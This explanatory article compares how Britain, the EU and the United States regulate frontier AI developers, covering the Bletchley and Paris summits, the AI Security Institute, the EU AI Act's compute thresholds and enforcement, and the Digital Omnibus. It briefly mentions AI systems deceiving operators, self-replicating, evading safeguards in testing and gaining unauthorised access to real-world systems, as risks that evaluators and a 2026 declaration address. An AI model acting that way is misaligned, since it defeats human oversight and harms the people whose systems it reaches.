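# The United Kingdom's divergence from the EU on frontier AI regulation

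## How Britain, the EU and the United States approached frontier AI before 2025

Frontier AI is the usual term in British policy for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Britain led the effort to get governments to discuss the risks of these models together, and it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the opening day the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had reached an agreement with the EU on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI.

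As of 4 December 2026, the EU had binding rules for the companies that develop frontier models and Britain had none, although the British government had promised a bill in 2024. The companies and the models they sell are largely the same in both places, so the difference comes from decisions that governments made or postponed, some of them before 2025.

### Why governments single out frontier developers

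*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems with comparable capacity for harm. The definition is relative, so a model that counts as frontier AI one year may not count two years later. This is workable in a declaration but awkward in a statute, because a company needs to know in advance whether a duty applies to it. Lawmakers have therefore used a measurable proxy, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

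The fullest British case for treating these developers separately is in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its February response to a consultation. The government still held that regulators should look at how people use most AI systems, since the risk depends on the setting. That approach works less well for a general-purpose model because it has many uses, and a single flaw can cause harm in healthcare and recruitment at the same time. The organisations that deploy the model may be unable to detect the flaw, and no single regulator's remit covers it.

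Officials illustrated the problem with a hypothetical case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The model learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. If she brings a discrimination claim, the accountancy firm will commonly be liable, although it is badly placed to find or fix the fault. Ministers concluded that developers of the most capable models had the least clear legal responsibilities and were least covered by existing regulation, while their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

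The recruitment case would apply to any widely used model, though, not only the most capable ones. A rule that covers only frontier models needs a further argument, which the Bletchley signatories supplied when they warned that the newest models may have dangerous capabilities that nobody fully understands, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Developers do not always know what a model can do until they test it.

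### Britain's principles, summits and testing institute

British policy in early 2023 leaned against any such rule. That March, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans), set out five principles for AI across the economy. Systems should work safely and withstand attack. The organisations behind them should be suitably open about their use and able to explain their results. Systems should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for what they do, and people harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it and obtain a remedy.

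Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, were to apply the principles in their own fields. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no legislation. They expected to later require regulators by law to have "due regard" to the principles, but said they would not do so if the voluntary arrangement worked. The duty would not have applied to the companies that build models.

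The white paper acknowledged that foundation models, the broad class of models trained on vast amounts of data that includes frontier models, posed a difficulty because large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It nonetheless called specific regulatory action "premature" and warned that placing too much responsibility on developers would hamper innovation. It also raised the possibility of requiring companies to report models above a certain size, measured by compute. The United States ordered a similar requirement seven months later, but Britain did not.

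By November 2023 the emphasis had moved to frontier AI. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the systems' safety. They also recognised that national approaches might differ with circumstances and legal frameworks. The declaration thus committed nobody to legislate, and governments could sign it whether they preferred statutes or voluntary promises. On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed government testing of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies in that group. China had signed the declaration but did not take part.

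At the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body that could do such testing. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute Blueprint* (2023) traces the institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had launched in April 2023 and later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to work with the institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

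The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff were to evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The evaluations would cover four areas:

- capabilities that could help a malicious user, for example in cybercrime or the making of weapons;
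- effects on society, such as manipulation or discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or self-replication.

Ministers gave two reasons for having the state do this work. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Tests related to national security also require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

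The same document limited AISI's role. AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. If its staff found a dangerous capability, their main recourse was to raise it with the developer and the rest of government. They could not demand a model to test and relied on voluntary access, meaning a developer's agreement to let them test it. By its third progress report, AISI had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, so the arrangement gave it some access early on.

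The consultation response of February 2024 went further than anything the government had previously published on the subject. Ministers expected that every country would eventually need binding measures for the most capable general-purpose models. They outlined a threshold combining training compute with capability tests, and mentioned possible duties on transparency, risk management and corporate governance. The voluntary approach had produced some results, as seven frontier companies had published their safety policies before the Bletchley summit at the technology secretary's request. But ministers conceded that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to govern if more firms built highly capable systems.

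The UK government said it would legislate only if ministers concluded that existing mitigations were no longer adequate, that they could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Ministers would also need to be confident that a mandate would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. The conditions had no date or measurable trigger, so the decision stayed entirely with ministers. In its briefing *United Kingdom* (2024), the law firm Baker McKenzie interpreted the government's response as suggesting that future regulation was inevitable. The firm also noted that an election was due that year and that the Labour Party, then ahead in the polls, had indicated it would bring in a stronger framework.

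Before the election, Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, where 16 companies signed another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks setting out when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that further organisations had joined by February 2025. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no regulator had the power to enforce them.

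There were already doubts about whether developers were complying with their voluntary commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a late-April Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had not yet given AISI that access. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements spoke for themselves. The Bletchley arrangement was only six months old at the time of the report, and the three developers had not necessarily refused access, but AISI had no legal power to make them provide it sooner.

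### The starting points in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Its draft, like the later British white paper, focused on uses of AI. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on those it classed as high-risk and left most alone. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on the providers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that November, preferring codes of conduct for these models. In December 2023, about five weeks after Bletchley, negotiators agreed on a set of duties for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for the most capable, which the Act presumes to be those above 10^25 operations of training compute. EU governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act entered into force that August,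 with the duties on general-purpose models to apply a year later. The EU thus began close to the British position and moved away from it during the negotiations.

President Joe Biden regulated frontier AI in the United States through an executive order, a directive from the president to federal agencies. He signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order (Federal Register, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's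 figure, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers did not need permission to release a model. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes his June 2026 order, which invites companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

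### Brexit and the two kinds of divergence

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, and EU law continued to apply there until the end of that year. The Commission proposed the AI Act less than four months later, too late for it to become part of the EU law that Britain kept after leaving. No British minister or member of the European Parliament voted on it. The Act is therefore not British law, though British companies that sell into the EU may have to comply with it. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, treated this as an advantage in her foreword to the UK government's white paper, writing that Britain was now "free to establish a regulatory approach" of its own. That freedom would also have allowed Parliament to copy the Act, improve on it or pass something stricter, so Brexit does not explain why Britain has no equivalent.

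Writers on relations between Britain and the EU distinguish passive from active divergence. Passive divergence occurs when the EU adopts new rules and Britain does not follow, as with the AI Act's duties on frontier developers. Active divergence occurs when Britain changes its own rules or adopts different ones. For instance, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions about individuals that Britain had inherited from EU data protection law.

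The distinction between active and passive divergence matters when judging whether Britain intended to diverge. Active divergence requires a decision that ministers must defend in Parliament. A passive gap can widen through delay, a shortage of parliamentary time or a wish to see how the EU's rules turn out, and it can narrow without any British action if the EU postpones or weakens its own law.

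### Four yardsticks

Britain would rank last of the three governments on statutes at most points in this history, but near the top on technical expertise within the state. Comparing them on four measures is therefore fairer than comparing statutes alone.

*Binding duties on developers* are things a company must do or face a penalty, so they don't include principles addressed to regulators or company pledges. In late January 2025, the EU had such duties in law, but they did not yet apply. The US federal government had just withdrawn its reporting requirement, and Britain had no such duties.

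*State testing capacity* is the staff, equipment and access a government needs to examine a model for itself. AISI gave Britain an early lead in this. Even a well-staffed institute learns little about a model that its developer withholds, so access needs separate attention.

Britain, the EU and the United States differed little in their international commitments on AI in 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists all three among the leaders who affirmed their cooperation on AI. In the more substantive Seoul ministerial statement, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports. Both agreements left each government free to decide what to require of companies.

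*Dependence on foreign firms or governments* limits what a country can achieve on the other three. Of the ten companies in the testing discussion at Bletchley, eight were American, one was French (Mistral), and one, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but an American owner. A British law on frontier AI would therefore apply mostly to foreign-controlled companies, and in February 2024 ministers still listed the "need for extraterritorial reach" among the issues they had to assess.

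## What EU law requires of frontier AI developers

Chapter V of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, sets out the EU's binding duties for frontier developers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the chapter applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and Google therefore have the same duties as Mistral.

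The Act calls these companies providers. All providers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce their risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents. Providers do not need a licence or the Commission's approval to release a model.

### Duties on every provider

The basic duties cover many models that are not considered frontier AI. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers, uses training compute as a rough guide to which models are general-purpose. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Smaller versions of a model that meets this test also count, according to Technology's Legal Edge's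 *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, lists four duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
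- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The duty to inform other companies would help the supplier in the British officials' recruitment example, though the supplier would still have to act on the information.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's parameters and architecture, is exempt from the two documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, so the documentation duties apply even to openly released frontier models. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions.

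### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

The Act calls the most capable group "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Steptoe describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, like the Bletchley one, so the Act adds a measurable test. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

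Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, operations, which is 20 per cent above the 10^25 threshold. The same model would have stayed below the threshold with fewer than about 8.3 trillion tokens.

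Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of this model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Training on this scale takes extensive planning, so the Act's drafters expected companies to know before they finish whether a model will meet the condition, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. A company that has committed to training on 10 trillion tokens cannot sensibly count the two weeks from the 8.3 trillionth token, when the model meets the condition, because it already knew that the model would get there.

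The formula gives only a rough estimate of the compute that matters under the Act, because it covers the main training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model with 150 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but further training that adds 15 per cent would take it over. The formula uses active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and multiplying by the full number would overstate their compute.

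A larger omission is that compute measures what went into a model, and the law is concerned with what the model can do. Better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when people use it, which adds nothing to the training total. The Act deals with this mismatch in three ways:

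- A provider above the line can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The provider has to prove the point, and if the Commission is not persuaded the model stays in the category.
- The Commission can designate a model below the line. The criteria include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* sets out. The European Commission also mentions the number of users and the model's access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.
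- The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including improvements in algorithms and hardware.

A fixed compute threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated quickly. As training budgets grow, more companies will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. The Commission can amend the threshold, but until it does, the presumption will cover more than the "most advanced" models.

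### The extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also adequately protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack, since anyone who steals a model can use it without the developer's safeguards.

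The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that discovers a dangerous capability during its own tests has therefore not had a serious incident, but it must still assess and reduce the risk.

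The duties are broad. The article does not specify which tests a provider must run, how much risk is acceptable or when to hold back a release. The EU left those questions to technical standards, which were not ready, and in the meantime to a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice

The Act required a code of practice by 2 May 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk.

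The safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. A company first writes a framework that explains how it will identify and manage severe risks and at what levels it would consider them unacceptable. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with the levels it set. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to delay or withdraw the model.

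The company reports its reasoning and results to the AI Office when it releases the model. It must usually also bring in independent evaluators, unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Under the chapter, a company has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

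Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024. The EU version goes further because a public authority receives the reports and can challenge them. But companies still choose their own thresholds, so two signatories could follow the same procedure and accept different levels of risk.

The companies that had signed the Code by early August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A year later, the European Commission wrote in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

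A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code, so Meta, which refused to sign, still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signing affects how a company proves compliance. A signatory can rely on the Code, and the AI Office can check its conduct against that text. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

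Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company will be found compliant. Under the Act, a company that follows an official European technical standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume at the outset that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The Code does not give this protection. For this reason, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Signing can still help a company that faces a fine, because the Commission must take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets one.

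### Powers and penalties

The duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them, and models already on sale received two further years.

| Date | What changed for providers |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained its powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

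National regulators enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It must entrust this work to the AI Office. A company that builds products on a model can complain to the office about the model's provider. A panel of independent scientists can also issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

An investigation would normally start with a request for documents or other information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can request access through the provider's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses can be fined. This power to compel access is the clearest practical difference from Britain, where AISI may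 have more experience testing frontier models but depends on voluntary access.

The Commission can require a provider to take steps to meet its basic duties. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Its strongest powers are to restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A provider may avoid this by offering its own commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

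Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, supplies misleading information or fails to take a required measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

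The Commission calls its informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the AI Office's first tool of choice, and has held them since the duties began in 2025. Shortly before its formal powers took effect in August 2026, it told providers that the dialogues would continue and might intensify. It said it might use those powers where dialogue was not enough.

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August 2026. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but a false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

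### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed a large part of the AI Act just before it was due to apply. The European Commission had proposed the changes after consultations in 2025 revealed problems with implementing the law, including delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up some of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies.

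The main delay is for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what people use AI for. Duties on systems for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties on AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video also got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to make their output identifiable as artificial, if the systems were on the market before August 2026.

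None of these delays applied to the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The compute threshold and the maximum fines also stayed the same, and the Commission's powers over frontier developers took effect on schedule. The Omnibus did remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. Providers can still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate, so the change makes little difference to companies that have signed one.

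The Omnibus strengthened supervision in one respect, by extending the AI Office's responsibility. The office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. It now also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own regulators. The EU has moved closer to Britain on regulating everyday uses of AI, at least until December 2027, but the two still differ on regulating frontier developers.

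### Whether the regime is too burdensome or too weak

Many companies objected to the Act's burden before the frontier duties took effect. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main obligations, among them those on general-purpose models, for two years. Google signed the Code but warned that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe. Meta argued that the Code's requirements went beyond the Act's.

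Meta has a point about the detail. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or a two-day reporting deadline, and a company that rejects the Code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate without knowing exactly what officials will accept. The general complaint about cost is weaker for frontier models. The strictest duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a company that can afford training on that scale can probably afford to document and test the result. Most leading developers had also promised similar work before the EU required it, and Mistral signed the Code within weeks of asking for a delay.

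EU lawmakers accepted part of the complaint. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they acknowledged that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, but attributed this to missing standards for high-risk systems and slow preparations by national governments. Both problems affect frontier developers less, because they have had a code to work from since July 2025 and deal with a single regulator.

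There is also a good case that enforcement is too weak. For a year, developers had binding duties but the Commission could not penalise them, and models released before August 2025 need not comply until August 2027. The AI Office does most of its work in private discussions with companies, and the Act protects the confidentiality of much of what they submit. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company has improved its practices or only supplied more paperwork. The Commission said these discussions are meant to improve how companies assess and reduce risk, but it gave no example of a practice that had changed.

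In the Omnibus, lawmakers call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and permanent expert staff to do its job within a reasonable time. This suggests they were not confident that it already had them. The wording is in the preamble and does not affect EU budget decisions, so it does not guarantee any additional posts.

The Commission presents the dialogues as a way to check compliance and answer providers' questions, with its formal powers in reserve. Companies may cooperate more in the dialogues because the alternative is a compulsory evaluation or a large fine, though this is hard to verify from outside. On 4 December 2026 the enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, and a contested case would take longer than that to reach a fine. A better early test of enforcement than fines is whether the AI Office uses its power to examine a model when the provider's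 own account leaves doubts about the model's safety.

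## The Paris summit declaration that Britain did not sign

France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The United States did not sign it either, but the EU and all 27 of its member states did. The declaration was far less demanding than the EU's duties on frontier developers, which began to apply six months later. Britain had started the summit series, and this was the first main declaration from the series that it did not sign.

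### What the signatories agreed

The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. They include China, India and close American allies such as Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Britain and the United States were the only members of the G7 group of large advanced economies that did not sign. They were the most prominent non-signatories but probably not the only ones, since participants came to the summit from more than 100 countries.

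The statement's six priorities are to widen access to AI, make it safe and trustworthy, encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration, ensure that AI benefits workers, make it sustainable "for people and the planet", and strengthen international cooperation on it. The practical measures were modest. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed a plan to monitor AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

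On governance, the signatories called for a "global reflection" on subjects including safety, human rights, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which UN members had already endorsed. They addressed safety in a single short paragraph, praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noting the voluntary commitments made there, and promising to keep working on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information.

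The statement was not binding. It sets no deadlines or penalties, creates no body to check what governments do, and does not ask them to pass laws, so China and the EU could both sign it although they regulate AI very differently. Signing would not have obliged Britain to copy the EU AI Act, so its refusal did not widen the legal gap with the EU. The refusal can, however, show how the government wanted to position itself between the EU and the US.

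### The reasons each government gave

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. On 11 February, a spokesperson objected that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that a spokesman for Downing Street, the prime minister's office, also said the declaration did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security".

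Both explanations cite security, but they otherwise differ. The complaint about unclear governance implies that the signatories should have agreed on something more definite, while the complaint about "opportunity" implies that the text might hold back the industry. The spokesman did not say which passage would do so.

The United States gave no formal reasons, according to the legal magazine Law Gazette. The best guide to its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on the same day. In the transcript published by The Spectator's *Read*, Vance told the other leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and urged European governments to look at AI with optimism rather than trepidation.

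Much of the speech was about EU law. Vance said that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, made smaller companies pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines. He also attacked the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and objected to governments deciding which opinions count as misinformation. He said that some foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that the United States would not accept that.

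Vance also spoke about China, without naming it. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports his warning that governments relying on cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes risk letting those regimes into their information infrastructure. Vance left after speaking. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who closed the summit, said that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that some regulation was necessary because people would reject AI they could not trust.

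Britain and the United States gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing. The British government wanted more in the declaration on governance and security risks, while Vance wanted governments to worry less about safety and to regulate less. Law Gazette described the two refusals at the time as "apparently for contrary reasons".

### How well the British explanation fits the text

The complaint about national security is accurate. The declaration does not mention national security, cyberattacks, biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. Governments had discussed such dangers at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Paris signatories took none of that work further. Britain had built its AI diplomacy around these risks, so it had good reason to consider the text a step backwards.

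The complaint about governance is also accurate, but it explains less. A call for "global reflection" leaves open who should set standards, who should test models and what should happen if a model fails. Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration at its own summit even though that text left the same questions open, so vagueness alone does not explain its refusal to sign in Paris.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. Ministers could reply that they objected to what the text left out. Those omissions explain why British officials were dissatisfied, but they do not fully explain the refusal to sign. A government that agrees with most of a non-binding declaration can sign it and say publicly what is missing, with little downside.

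Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, warned in the charity's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal risked undercutting Britain's "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and ethical AI. His main worry was misinformation, and he wanted ministers to stop leaving decisions about misleading AI-generated content to technology companies. The Paris text would have done little about that, since it contains only a general promise to keep addressing risks to reliable information. Dudfield's point about reputation is stronger, because Britain had asked other governments to join it at Bletchley despite their different approaches and was now declining to do the same for France.

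The government kept to its explanation. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, wrote to Lord Effingham on 24 July to answer a question he had asked in the House of Lords that month. She repeated both objections in almost the same words as the February statement. The letter is weak evidence that the explanation was complete, because it gives no example of a passage that Britain had wanted to add or remove.

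Twycross also wrote that British legislation on AI "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". The Paris statement had far more signatories than the Bletchley Declaration, but it barely set out an approach to security. The letter is therefore consistent with the government's February position, which prioritised agreement on specific risks over a broad statement of principles.

### Whether Britain followed Washington

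A Downing Street spokesman denied that the United States had influenced the decision, saying "This isn't about the US" and that the decision was about Britain's own national interest. The denial is weak evidence, because a government that had followed Washington would have had every reason to issue the same one. Asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France, the spokesman said no.

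Circumstantial evidence suggests that American views influenced Britain's decision. The British and American refusals to sign became public on the same day. According to accounts mentioned in a Press Association report carried by LBC, the United States had objected to the wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". President Donald Trump had also just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect both Britain and the EU. The BBC reported that Britain did not plan to retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with the Trump administration while building closer ties with the EU. Siding with France against the United States on a non-binding declaration would have brought Britain few benefits and some risk.

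UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal for a similar reason, saying it could preserve opportunities to work closely with American partners. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, also questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy. His comments may indicate what Downing Street meant by "opportunity" in its statement, although UKAI was giving its own view and not the government's.

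The evidence that Britain was not simply copying Washington is more specific. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, as the government's spokesperson and Twycross both pointed out. Sustainability was reportedly one of the subjects the Americans objected to, so a government that was simply copying Washington would probably not have signed an agreement on it. The cybersecurity agreement and the renaming of AISI three days after the summit both fit the British complaint that the main text neglected security.

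The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks that Vance's speech prompted the British refusal. The two came hours apart, but the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU officials sent member governments the text for adoption on 7 February, four days before Vance spoke. If British officials had it at about the same time, as invited governments normally would, they could have decided before the speech. They could equally have heard the American objections in private by then.

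Canada, Japan and Australia also depend on the United States for their security, yet they signed, so the American refusal did not oblige allies to refuse. British ministers may have given American opinion more weight than those governments did, but the events in Paris do not show that any American official asked them to. The most defensible conclusion is that Britain had a genuine objection to the text, and that the American refusal made it much easier to act on that objection, because if Britain had refused alone it would have had to explain itself to every other member of the G7.

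### The declarations of autumn 2026

Britain's refusal to sign in Paris may have been an isolated disagreement over a weak text. Two declarations from late 2026 are a partial test of this, because both deal with the security risks that Britain had accused the Paris signatories of neglecting.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the first of these at the UN on 21 September 2026. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories warn that capable AI systems have recently evaded safeguards in testing, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They make three requests:

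- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and help countries in every region to obtain scientific expertise;
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

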